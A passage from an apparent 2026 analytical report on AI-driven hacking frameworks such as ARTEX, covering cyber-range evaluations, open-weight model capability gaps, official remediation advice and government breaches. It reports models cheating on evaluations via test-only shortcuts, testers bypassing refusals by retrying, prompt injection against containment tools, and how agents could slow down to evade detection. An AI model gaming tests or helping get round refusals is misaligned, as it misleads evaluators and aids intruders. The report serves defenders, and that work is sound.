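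Other tests from 2026 had more mixed results. *AgentCyberRange*, a June study using an open set of practice networks, found that agents often missed hidden ways in, gave different results from one run to the next and failed at long chains of steps after a break-in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, describes attacks on current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category.

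Models can also score well by cheating, and in July AISI reported finding this in all of its cyber evaluations. A cheating model may reach the goal by a shortcut that exists only in the test, so researchers have to read the records of a run before counting it as a success.

### Why cheap models may be enough

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, with OpenAI's cooperation. An intruder wouldn't have that cooperation but can download an open-weight model, one with published parameters, and run it with nobody watching. On October 16, *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put such models six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored about the same as the best closed models had half a year earlier.

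In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so Epoch's higher estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again. The gap in AISI's tests also varied by task. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was four months behind on narrow technical problems but nearly seven months behind on the ranges, where a model has to carry out a long plan. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

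A model that is months behind the leading ones can still be good enough for an intruder's target. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. Yet these models, along with DeepSeek's cheaper Flash, were enough for the Cairn espionage campaign. An agent that can complete only the first third of a long attack may still get what its operator wants from a target with default passwords or openly accessible data.

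AISI calculated that a full-length run of 100 million tokens on its ranges cost about $85 with the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An intruder could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts probably wouldn't get DeepSeek past a step it can't do, but the intruder could use each one on a different target.

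Tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen also suggest that the choice of model often matters less than one might expect. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that every model, American or Chinese, open or closed, scored close to the maximum against a planted flaw, while all nine scored zero against a real, unknown flaw in a large software library. Models would then differ mainly on tasks between these extremes. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues, much as TrustedSec did about ARTEX, that testing models alone "materially understates the risk".

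Open-weight models can also do harder work than trying known flaws. On October 29, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Google's exploit_agent case involved the same kind of work.

Refusals are a small obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's narrow tasks, but the testers got past this by retrying. GLM-5.2 refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

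AISI was already testing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if Epoch's gap holds, an open-weight model that can solve Zero Energy could appear in the spring of 2027. This is a rough guess, and AISI cautioned in July that its estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jumps closed models made that spring.

### How the tests compare with real intrusions

In both tests and real attacks, single steps are fast, but a whole attack still tends to take many hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours, not far from the 23-hour average for successful Cairn intrusions in NorForge's study. The much shorter times in headlines are usually the fastest ones, as with Microsoft's three-hour ARTEX intrusions. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took about a third of its median time.

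The tests also show that working in parallel helps, though they measured different kinds of parallel work. When ARTEMIS found a promising lead, it could immediately start a sub-agent to investigate, and it ran up to eight sub-agents at once. By contrast, one of the best human testers noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. In real attacks, the larger gain seems to come from attacking many organizations at the same time, which none of these tests measured.

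The evidence is less consistent on whether AI agents rely on known flaws. Zealot and most real intrusions relied on familiar mistakes. On November 24, the NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" in the attacks it was seeing (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A week later, AISI described models doing original security research. Both accounts can be right, because the NCSC was describing intruders who mostly use cheap models or stolen access against poorly maintained systems, while AISI tested the strongest models it could get against a network without obvious mistakes. The medical imaging zero-day suggests that the difference between the two is already starting to shrink.

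The biggest difference from real networks is the lack of defenders. AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent could get credit for later steps even if a real defender would have caught it early on. Zero Energy added automated protection but nobody to respond to it. This probably inflates the agents' results a good deal, because their activity is easy to detect. In *AgentCyberRange*, they set off honeypots, which are decoy systems that no legitimate user has a reason to touch, and left other warning signs. Storm-0940's failed password guessing would also have been hard to miss. But many real victims have nobody watching their networks at night, so a range without defenders is more realistic for them.

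The design of *Synthetic APTs* (2026) could help settle this. In every experiment, the researchers put a defending AI agent into the network 30 minutes before the attacking one. They can measure how long the attacker goes unnoticed, which of its actions reveal it, and whether it can continue once the defender responds.

In some ways the tests are harder than real attacks. Zero Energy's models had no internet access, so they couldn't use the stores of leaked passwords and other outside services that Cisco Talos describes. They also had no help from a person, whereas Vapor Panda's operator gave the agents keys from an earlier theft. AISI didn't measure how much better its models would do with a skilled person guiding them.

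An intruder, unlike a model being tested, can also choose which company to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made no progress against Zero Energy, but someone using it to make money would have moved on to another company.

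## The remediation guidance and the evidence behind it

Mandiant and GTIG wrote Google's October paper as remediation guidance, meaning advice on repairing the weaknesses an intruder would use. Coverage of Google's warnings has concentrated on the attackers. Reed, for example, names the frameworks and explains what intruders do with them but lists none of Google's remedies. The FBI, CISA and Cisco Talos have each published advice, separate from Google's, on defending against the same frameworks, although CISA refers its readers to Google's paper and is unlikely to contradict it.

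The FBI's December warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), gives the most detailed reasons for its advice. Some of its measures remove something an agent needs, such as a reachable server or a working password, and these protect equally well against fast and slow intruders. Monitoring and isolation help only if the defender acts before the intruder finishes, so they are the most vulnerable to attacks at machine speed.

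### Reducing what agents can reach

An agent working from the internet can attack only machines that respond to it. CISA therefore tells organizations to limit internet-facing systems and add other protections to any that must stay online. The FBI wants them to start with an inventory that includes supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, legacy services, links to other companies' software, and applications that business units set up themselves.

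The inventory matters because organizations often don't know what they have. Suppose the manufacturer's sales department paid an outside firm five years ago for a tool that calculates quotes, and nobody in IT has heard of it. Until recently the tool was fairly safe in practice, because it wasn't worth a skilled intruder's time.

*ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that agents have ended this protection because they make it practical to study custom applications, forgotten web addresses, the change history of published code and archived copies of a company's website. Roth concludes that organizations need "defensive minimalism", which means limiting what outsiders can reach to only the functions that people need for their jobs.

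This goes further than closing forgotten systems, because it would also remove functions that people occasionally use. The manufacturer can't close its supplier portal, but it could delete the quote tool and turn off the parts of the portal that no supplier has used for a year. Each removal may annoy someone, so the security team needs enough authority to insist.

Unlike patching, removing a server from the public internet also works against flaws nobody knows about. No patch existed for the medical imaging program when the agents found their way in, but they could not have attacked it from outside if the university had not exposed the server.

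Removal is less effective against intruders who enter through a trusted partner, as in the ConnectWise case. The FBI's November alert lists similar routes, including a vendor's stolen credentials and a trust relationship between an organization's cloud account and a partner's. An inventory that covers only machines would leave out these routes.

### Breaking the chains to administrator access

Companies usually fix flaws in order of severity, using a scanner that rates each flaw by itself. The FBI considers this a poor defense against AI agents, which quickly combine minor misconfigurations to gain administrative control. It advises removing exposures that lie on a path to critical systems or sensitive data, whatever their individual ratings.

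In the hypothetical test of the manufacturer's network, staff who worked through the findings in order of severity might have reached the three that led to the backup account only after several hundred others, or never.

Kohler (2026), in *The FBI ARTEX Advisory and the Paths to Your Critical Systems*, recommends mapping "identity attack paths", the chains of accounts and permissions through which one login leads to another, and cutting them before agents find them. The benefit is clearest where many paths meet. Suppose 20 office accounts can each reach administrator rights by five routes, and all 100 paths pass through the backup account. Removing that account's administrator rights closes all 100 paths, while closing one of the five routes leaves 80 open.

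Kohler writes for SpecterOps, which sells software for finding such points, so the company benefits if readers agree. But the reasoning doesn't depend on its product, and CISA reaches a similar conclusion, advising that every account, role and process have only the permissions it needs.

Keeping the map accurate is the hard part. An administrator who restores the backup account's old rights during an emergency reopens all 100 paths and may forget to remove the rights afterward. CISA also recommends segmenting the network, or putting barriers between its parts. A barrier between the office computers and the servers limits the damage from a path missing from the map.

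### Machine credentials and management consoles

Programs sign in to other programs with keys and tokens, and these machine credentials often stay valid for years. The FBI says intruders are taking over these credentials instead of installing malicious software, because using the credentials blends in with normal business. The FBI recommends replacing permanent credentials with short-lived tokens that permit only a specific task.

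Short-lived tokens mainly protect against old leaks. Vapor Panda's agent got into the Greek government's mail with keys from a 2022 export, and a token that expired after an hour would have been useless to it. They protect less against an agent already inside the network, which tries new credentials within seconds. A one-hour token stolen at a random moment has 30 minutes left on average, enough for about 135 commands at the pace Huntress recorded. An agent that controls the program requesting the tokens can also request another.

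Against that agent, a credential's narrow permissions matter more than its short life, because they limit what the 135 commands can do. The FBI's November alert describes agents that worked out what stolen credentials for Microsoft's cloud could do, using checks that took less than a second. Some checks tested whether an action would be allowed without carrying it out. An agent will therefore probably soon find any unnecessary permission, though defenders can watch for a sudden run of such checks.

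Narrow permissions can't remove every risk. ConnectWise's backup service had to read its customers' data, so its credentials would always have been valuable to a thief. But a backup service presumably has little need to change who holds privileged roles.

For human accounts, CISA recommends phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, in which a login also requires something like a hardware key that works only with the genuine site. This would have stopped the Cairn attackers who got in with only a guessed password. It doesn't protect machine credentials, because no person is present to use the key.

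Management interfaces need their own protection because whoever controls one can often control hundreds of machines. The FBI lists the consoles for cloud accounts, network devices, backup systems and hypervisors (software that runs many virtual machines on one computer). Organizations should make these consoles reachable only from trusted networks or through dedicated connections for administrators. An outside agent then has to break into another system before it can try a password on the console.

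The FBI gives similar advice for the interfaces developers use to publish code to web servers, including restricting who holds the credentials and disabling simple password sign-in where nobody needs it. Its November alert reported that intruders had run their own commands through an administrative interface in Microsoft's web hosting service, which helps explain the advice.

Administrators will find the extra step inconvenient. The private connection also becomes a target. In the Greek case, the intruder entered the internal network with a leaked VPN key. A company that puts its consoles behind a VPN therefore has to replace the VPN's keys as carefully as any others.

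### Detecting agents by noise and name

Agents generate a lot of detectable activity because they try many things quickly. The FBI tells defenders to look for bursts of traffic, rapid requests to many APIs, and accounts created within seconds. CISA also tells them to look for disabled security tools and outgoing traffic that is unusual for the system sending it. For example, a print server that starts uploading gigabytes to an unfamiliar address deserves attention whether or not an agent is involved.

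OffSeq's *ARTEX and AI-Powered Red Teaming Tools* (2026), a partly machine-written summary of a Unit 42 report, describes a "think-then-act" rhythm. This rhythm probably occurs because the model pauses to choose an action, and a tool then sends its requests all at once.

Some traces point to ARTEX in particular. According to the FBI, the tool's name may appear in file names and in the field where a program identifies itself to a server. Huntress reports recurring strings of characters alongside the leaked intent IDs. These traces are useful because many operators keep the default settings. But anyone who maintains a fork can change a name in minutes, and the FBI warns that intruders may change how their tools identify themselves after the initial reconnaissance. Searching for the names will catch careless intruders, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that no intruder is present.

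The FBI also lists about a hundred internet addresses in its warning and advises investigating each one before blocking it. Cloud companies reassign addresses, so one that an intruder used in October might belong to a supplier's ordering system in December.

An operator could also tell the agents to slow down, which would hide them more easily inside a network than while they are searching for a way in. The intruder at the Dutch vulnerability institute sent more than 450,000 requests, which would have taken about 312 days at one a minute. But an intruder could spread the 270 commands that Huntress saw in an hour over a 40-hour working week, at about seven an hour, and few defenders would notice. Slowing down would still give the defender more time to respond.

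DiMolfetta (2026), in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, reports that Amazon executives warn that attackers can blend in even when their tools leave recognizable traces. The ConnectWise attack suggests one way this can happen. The sign-in attempts were conspicuous across 2,250 tenants, but each customer could see only the attempts against its own tenant, and those came from a service it had already approved. Microsoft was much better placed to see the pattern. The same problem arises on a smaller scale inside a company when each server keeps its own records. CISA recommends collecting these records in a separate, monitored system that an intruder can't easily alter.

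#### Giving agents less to learn from

In its summary, OffSeq also suggests serving generic error messages and slowing suspicious traffic without announcing it. Both measures target the agent loop. If the supplier portal answers every failure with the same short message, the agent has to guess what went wrong, and each guess takes time and adds noise.

Honest suppliers would also get less help when they fill in a form incorrectly, so the portal should log the detailed error internally for support staff. OffSeq gives no measurement of how much the tactic slows an agent. Agents spent 16 hours on failed techniques at an East Asian university, which suggests that a patient operator may tolerate a lot of failure.

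### Automatic containment

Containment means stopping an intruder from going further, for example by revoking a stolen credential or cutting an infected computer off from the network. The FBI recommends automating these actions and having security staff review them afterward. The reason, according to Cisco Talos, is that frameworks can work too fast for people to identify, assess and react to an attack in time.

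CISA is more cautious. It advises organizations to name the people who may carry out "preapproved and tested" containment actions. A person still decides to act, but doesn't have to find a manager first. This matters because much of the delay comes after the alert. Roth, quoted by Zorz, estimates that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline "can still take an hour".

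#### A three-hour intrusion and a four-hour queue

Suppose agents need three hours to gain privileged access at the manufacturer, roughly the pace of the faster ARTEX intrusions that Microsoft timed. An analyst reviews the company's alerts every four hours, at midnight, 4:00 a.m. and so on. The agents start at 12:30 a.m. and set off an alert immediately. They have administrator rights by 3:30. The analyst reads the alert at 4:00, spends an hour getting permission to disconnect the supplier portal, and disconnects it at 5:00, an hour and a half after the agents gained those rights.

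If software instead disables the account and isolates the server within five minutes of the alert, by 12:35, the agents will still have nearly all their work to do.

An attack that starts at 12:30 is unlucky for the manufacturer because the next review is three and a half hours away. The average wait is two hours if attacks are equally likely to start at any time. The chance of acting in time is (3 − *a* − *d*) / *r*, where *a* is the number of hours before the first alert, *d* is the time needed to decide and act, and *r* is the time between reviews. Results below zero count as 0% and those above one as 100%. The table shows the results for three arrangements that rely on people, and also includes automatic containment.

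| First alert | Review every 4 hours, 1 hour to decide | Review every 4 hours, preapproved action in 10 minutes | Review every hour, 1 hour to decide | Automatic action in 5 minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At the start | 50% | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| After 1 hour | 25% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| After 2 hours | 0% | 21% | 0% | 100% |

Preapproval gives a large improvement and requires only some meetings and a rehearsal. More frequent reviews help more when the alert comes early, but not when it comes late, because the hour spent deciding uses up all the remaining time. Automatic action succeeds in every row, assuming the software is configured to act on the alert.

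At the Dutch institute, the agents went from initial access to full control in 12 minutes. Even with an analyst who acted instantly, an hourly review would have had only a one-in-five chance of catching them in time. An automatic response that took five minutes would have worked only if an alert had triggered it within the first seven minutes.

Acting late is still better than not acting, because an intruder with administrator rights usually has data left to find and copy. The analyst who disconnects the portal at 5:00 may still prevent the theft. But disconnecting it isn't enough, even early on, because agents may already hold other credentials. In the ransomware case that Unit 42 investigated, the agents had set up several ways back in.

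#### The cost of isolating a healthy system

Automatic containment will sometimes cut off an uncompromised machine. An accountant who runs a large year-end export, or an administrator who updates 200 computers at once, can resemble an AI agent.

Whether it is worth isolating a machine after an alert depends on the machine. Suppose that wrongly isolating the manufacturer's order server costs $20,000 in lost production, and that failing to isolate it during a real intrusion costs $1 million. If *p* is the probability that an alert is real, isolation costs less on average when *p* × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − *p*) × $20,000, or when *p* is above about 2%. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $100 of somebody's time and the potential loss from an intrusion is the same, the threshold is about one in 10,000.

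A rule that only just met the 2% threshold would wrongly stop production 49 times for every real intrusion it caught, and managers would probably turn it off long before a real one came. In a hospital, a wrong isolation could also harm patients, which is hard to include in the same calculation.

An intruder might even cause wrong isolations on purpose. If a burst of odd traffic is enough to disconnect a server, someone could disrupt a company by sending one to every server it has. Account lockouts, an old form of automatic containment, have the same weakness. They appear to have worked well against Storm-0940, since most of its 151,000 failed sign-ins were to locked accounts, but a lock can also keep out the account's owner.

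Language models add a further risk when they make the containment decision. The FBI warns of prompt injection through the emails, invoices or customer tickets that a company's internal AI tools read, and says such tools should not be able to make payments, modify records or change system settings without a person's approval. A model that reads security logs may be reading text an intruder wrote, and isolating a server changes a system setting. A company can follow both pieces of advice if fixed rules trigger the automatic actions and the model helps the analyst investigate. Cisco Talos expects AI to improve the speed and scale of defenders' response, and this arrangement would capture at least part of that gain.

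Intruders don't face these problems, since they lose little if their agents crash a victim's server. *One does not simply defend agentically*, by Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. Chismon quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that "all defensive problems are political problems". The analyst who waits an hour for permission has a political problem, and faster software won't solve it unless managers agree beforehand on what the software may disconnect.

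The manufacturer could sensibly isolate laptops and end suspicious login sessions automatically, because both actions are easy to reverse, and leave decisions about the order server to a named person authorized in advance. Someone would have to be awake to make those decisions, so the company would need night staff or an outside monitoring service.

#### Attacking the attacker's console

*ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked* (Jungco, 2026) reports that ARTEX has security flaws of its own. A victim who used them to shut down the console behind an attack would often be breaking the law, and the console may be running on a computer that the intruder stole from someone else. In the article, an expert at the security company Arctic Wolf advises defenders on how to prioritize detection, prevention and containment on their own systems.

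### Testing with the attackers' tools

The FBI recommends automated testing so that defenders find routes to higher privileges before an intruder's agents do. OffSeq, in its summary of Unit 42's work, suggests running the same frameworks that attackers use.

Frequent testing helps mainly by shortening the time between a mistake and the next test. If the manufacturer commissions one penetration test a year, that time is six months on average for a mistake made on a random day. With a weekly test, it is three and a half days. An intruder's agent could still find the mistake before the test, but the intruder would have to be looking during those few days.

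Testing helps only if someone fixes what it finds. If a tool reports 30 findings a week and the team can fix ten, the backlog will exceed 1,000 after a year. The FBI's advice about paths is also useful here, because the team can start with the findings that lead to a critical system.

The tests also carry risks. A framework that runs every week needs credentials and keeps a record of every unfixed flaw, so the company has to protect it at least as well as the systems it tests. Its agents may also lock accounts or overload old machines.

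The security team also has to tell its own tests from attacks. Ignoring all traffic labeled as an authorized scan would be dangerous, since the FBI has seen intruders use such labels. It is safer to recognize tests by their source machine and scheduled time, and to let some of them set off alerts to check that the alerts work.

### How well the measures have worked

The FBI's November alert is some of the most direct evidence that ordinary defenses can stop these agents. Intruders tried to reach domain controllers with four known techniques, most of which rely on stolen or intercepted login data instead of a password, but endpoint protection blocked them. The software evidently detected what the agents were doing and responded without human intervention.

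The same alert also shows the limits of this protection. It lists the theft of the key a domain uses to confirm the identity of all its users, which normally requires control of the domain or rights close to that. Some intruders therefore got that far, though it's unclear from the alert whether those victims had endpoint protection. Agents also looked for Windows computers without CrowdStrike's software, which suggests that partial coverage is itself a weakness. If 380 of the manufacturer's 400 computers have protection, the agents will look for the other 20.

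Unit 42's ransomware case supports controls against unapproved changes, because one stopped the attacker from planting backdoors in the company's cloud configuration. The agents in Unit 42's Cairn study made no progress against nine of 19 organizations. That result is harder to use as evidence for specific measures because the published accounts don't describe what defenses the nine had, and some may have had fewer systems online.

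These are all individual cases. Comparing victims with non-victims would not show which security measure made the difference, because organizations that do one well tend to do others well too. A company with protective software on every computer, for example, has probably also replaced its old keys.

In the British AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra took control in every run despite protections similar to those in the official advice. The test had a misconfigured router and no human defenders, but the result still suggests that some of these measures may be much weaker against the strongest models than against the cheap ones most intruders use.

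No known controlled trial has tested all the recommended protections together. One seems feasible, since researchers already have practice networks and agents to attack them. They could run the same agents against a network with none of the protections, then add limited exposure, repaired paths, short-lived credentials, restricted consoles and automatic containment one at a time. A typical Zero Energy run cost $168, so 12 runs on each of the six versions would cost about $12,000 in model fees. Building realistic networks, with simulated staff whose normal work could trigger false alarms, would cost far more.

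### Whether the old advice is enough

Almost nothing in the official advice is new. Security teams have heard for decades that they should patch, limit permissions and take unneeded systems offline, and some experts think doing this properly is still enough. The title of the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* sums up the reasoning, which CISA shares. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports the NCSC's view that the agents use common security tools that give attackers no new abilities.

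Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It names six groups that have misused the tool, including Storm-0940 and Salt Typhoon, and says they used it to speed up their existing reconnaissance and attacks on credentials and web applications. Defenses that stopped those methods last year should mostly still stop them.

The old advice came with deadlines that no longer hold. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) covers the automated exploitation that Google described in November, which leaves less time to install a patch. Suppose a manufacturer patches its portal 14 days after a patch is released. If attackers need ten days to produce an exploit, the portal is vulnerable for four days. If they need one day, the same schedule leaves it vulnerable for 13.

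Defenders were losing response time before AI hacking frameworks became common. Binary Defense's *Attackers Went Agentic First* cites Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, which reports that the median time intruders took to pass access to a victim's network to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Binary Defense attributes the drop to intruders installing the second group's malware in advance, so AI may have played no part. Defenders who planned to use those eight hours had lost them before ARTEX existed, although the figure covers only the handover and not the whole intrusion.

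Both sides recommend nearly the same repairs. The reply about deadlines seems right for patching, monitoring and response, but it applies much less to removing systems the company doesn't need. Once the manufacturer has deleted the forgotten quote tool, it doesn't matter how quickly an agent could have broken into it. Removal also doesn't have to be repeated or require anyone to work overnight, so it is a good place for a company with a small security staff to start. If the company needs a system but can't patch it quickly, CISA advises it to consider taking the system offline or adding other protections.

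## Government alerts and the withdrawal of the tools

Much of the official advice on these frameworks comes from two FBI documents, an alert about ARTEX on November 13 and a broader announcement on December 5. Between those dates, Italy and Switzerland issued warnings, and US newspapers began to connect ARTEX with break-ins at government agencies. By the end of November, the owners of ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI had withdrawn their free versions, but copies had already spread.

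### What the FBI based its alerts on

The November document is a FLASH, an FBI alert that gives security staff the techniques and technical traces of a current threat. The FBI cites outside research for most of its main claims in the alert. According to YAC News, the ConnectWise account comes from Microsoft, and the South Korean figures come from CrowdStrike, Zscaler and CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for the European Union's institutions. Both campaigns that the FBI singled out were therefore already public.

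The alert's long table of techniques has no such references, but several entries closely match CrowdStrike's report on Vapor Panda, published two weeks earlier. They include the administrator's pass forged with old keys, the stolen VPN settings and the search for machines without CrowdStrike's software. The FBI may have seen the same things in its own cases, but CrowdStrike's report is the simpler explanation. The alert is best read as a summary of research that the FBI found credible. That judgment has some value because the FBI can compare company reports with confidential cases, but the alert adds few new observations.

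The FBI named ten industries in the alert, but Greig overstates the alert's scope, writing that attackers used ARTEX to breach "dozens of critical sectors".

The December announcement differs in several ways:

| | November 13 | December 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | ARTEX | ARTEX and other frameworks |
| Main basis | Company research | "Reports made to the FBI and FBI investigations" |
| Activity since at least | August | October |
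| Targets | Ten industries, including government | Critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement |
| Campaigns described | South Korean finance, ConnectWise | None |

The most important change was in the source of the evidence. In December, the FBI described files from the attackers' own infrastructure, which means somebody had examined their servers. The files included scripts for testing login pages and guessing passwords through proxies, long lists of the targets' web addresses, and saved replies in which a site had refused access.

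These files are good evidence of the methods the attackers tried, but the announcement is much weaker evidence of damage, because the saved refusals record failed attempts and the FBI does not give a number of victims.

The FBI also listed signs to help investigators tell ARTEX apart from other frameworks, but it notes that one of them, rapid queries to many interfaces, may come from any of the frameworks. Investigators may therefore attribute some intrusions to ARTEX that involved another tool, or miss some that did involve ARTEX.

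### The term "super intelligence"

The FBI's wording follows President Trump's September 29 executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The order directs federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Some agencies still write "AI", according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

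The term is confusing because AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that exceeds human abilities, while the FBI applies it to existing systems. In November, the FBI listed the models behind ARTEX's "SI agents", including DeepSeek and Kimi, which anyone can use. In December, it also applied "SI" to the tools companies use to read emails and invoices.

### The Italian and Swiss warnings

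Cybersecurity agencies in Italy and Switzerland published warnings in the last full week of November. According to The Hacker News, the agencies named ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, Cairn, PentAGI and DeepSeek Harness. The Swiss agency and its British counterpart are both called the National Cyber Security Centre, so "the NCSC" may mean either.

Italy's incident response team said that agents in the campaigns it had observed wrote malicious code in real time to evade endpoint defenses. It did not say how often the code worked, so its statement does not contradict the FBI's examples of endpoint protection blocking agents, though defenders should still expect that protection to fail sometimes.

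The Italian team also said that the tools help attackers, "even those with little structure". This is narrower than the FBI's claim about people with minimal technical expertise. A skilled person working alone would have little structure, and the South Korean case may have involved someone like that.

The warnings show that concern about the frameworks extended beyond the United States and the security companies selling there. It is harder to tell how much independent evidence they add, because the quoted passages don't give the number of campaigns or identify who investigated them.

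### The November outages

The FBI published its ARTEX alert on a Friday, during a series of technical failures. Microsoft 365 had gone down the day before, and the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for several hours on the same day as the alert. Large banks had problems on Monday, and the National Security Agency (NSA) confirmed trouble with its internal systems on Tuesday.

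By then, a post on X about the alert from the FBI's Dallas office had more than 5 million views, according to Newsweek's *What is ARTEX? What to know about FBI's recent AI warning* (2026). Readers that day could easily have taken it as an explanation for the outages, and the FBI had to point out that the alert was several days old.

An unnamed FBI official said that ARTEX did not appear to be connected to the outages at the NSA, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft or the aviation agency, according to ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026). Newsweek reports that faulty networking equipment caused the flight stoppage and that Microsoft blamed a technical issue. The NSA said its disruption happened during routine maintenance but did not explain what went wrong.

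The official's statement also covered a clear attack. Hackers had exploited a flaw in Optimizely, a service companies use to adjust their websites, and put malicious code on the sites of at least 178 organizations. The official saw no connection between this attack and ARTEX either.

The official's "does not appear" was cautious and came only days after the incidents, but a week later officials and the affected businesses were still saying that cyberattacks had not caused the outages. AI may have contributed indirectly to some of the disruption. US officials said organizations were having to quickly patch software flaws that AI had found, and rushed changes can break systems.

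### The breaches of US government systems

A separate set of incidents does have a reported link to ARTEX. The New York Times broke the first story on November 24, which The Straits Times reprinted as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). Intruders had entered a system that analyzes public and commercially available material for the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and exposed some unclassified information. Such information can still be sensitive, because data bought from commercial vendors can reveal a lot when combined.

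The breach is well established. The news site CyberScoop confirmed it separately, according to ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA’s Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026), and an ODNI official told the Times that the breach had not disrupted critical capabilities. The link to ARTEX is less certain. Some of the Times' unnamed sources believed the intruders had used ARTEX, and the trade publication Nextgov reported the same, but neither the CIA nor ODNI confirmed it. Nobody had published the technical traces that outsiders would need to check the link.

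On December 4, the Times reported that officials had become more confident that hackers tied to China were responsible. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the report, in which some officials and experts said the same hackers had probably also hit the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country use to share information about suspects.

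The table separates what officials acknowledged from what reporters learned about the tool.

| Incident | Public acknowledgment | Reported link to ARTEX |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis system | ODNI | Yes, from unnamed officials and others |
| FBI crime database | Trump and the intelligence director, in interviews | Yes, from unnamed officials and experts |
| Agriculture Department payment systems | The department | Yes, from unnamed officials and experts |
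| Optimizely | The company | None, according to an FBI official |
| Microsoft, JPMorgan, flight and NSA outages | The organizations affected | None, according to an FBI official |

The FBI made no public statement about the database. The Associated Press's *FBI Investigating Apparent Hack of Its Key National Criminal Justice Database* (2026) relied on an unnamed source. Trump told Fox News that "it's not good", and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on television that the FBI had an incident and was dealing with it.

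#### The case for Chinese involvement

YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) lists the evidence that officials gave the Times: the use of ARTEX, other forensic details and the choice of targets.

The use of ARTEX is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence. The tool's author is Chinese, but anyone could download it. Of the six groups that Microsoft has linked to it, two are Chinese state groups, two are North Korean and two are criminal gangs. The choice of targets is more informative, because criminals seeking money would have little use for an intelligence analysis system. But other governments would also want access to that system, and the farm payment system might interest a criminal. The forensic details could be the strongest evidence, but officials have not published them.

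SpyCloud, a security company in Texas, studied a server that the hackers appeared to be renting and found that its activity matched working hours in China. Several other countries share that time zone, and a careful intruder can work at misleading hours. Agents can also run around the clock, so the pattern is useful only if it reflects when a person was giving instructions.

Officials told the Times that it was unusual for Chinese operators to succeed at so many break-ins at once. They thought AI had probably made this possible, which fits CrowdStrike's account that ARTEX widened Vapor Panda's range of targets. Joe Lin, who runs the offensive cyber company Twenty, said that working this fast sacrifices stealth and depth. Less stealth would help explain why several agencies discovered intruders within a few weeks.

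A recent Justice Department correction is a reason for caution about early accounts. In August, the department announced that a Chinese contractor's tools had been used against several US institutions, but later said that the Senate and the Federal Reserve had been targets, not victims. No US agency has publicly blamed China for the November breaches, and the Chinese embassy objected to what it called the use of cybersecurity "to smear China".

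Some of the coverage also went beyond the evidence. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* carries a Reuters story under a headline that refers to "classified" systems. The Times had reported in November that classified material was not at risk, and Reuters said it could not verify the December report. ARTEX probably played a part in the intelligence breach, since sources told two publications that it did. China's responsibility is plausible, but the evidence for it comes almost entirely from anonymous sources.

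### The end of the free versions

In an October 8 statement, Autumn-27 disowned the attacks, closed the ARTEX project and wrote that the tool was for learning, research and authorized testing. The Wall Street Journal has identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer.

In the last line of the statement, the developer wrote that ARTEX would receive no more updates and would become closed source. The first part suggests the end of development, but the second would make more sense if the developer planned to keep using the code or working on it privately. Visitors to GitHub can't tell whether the project was deleted or made private, because the site shows the same "not found" page in both cases.

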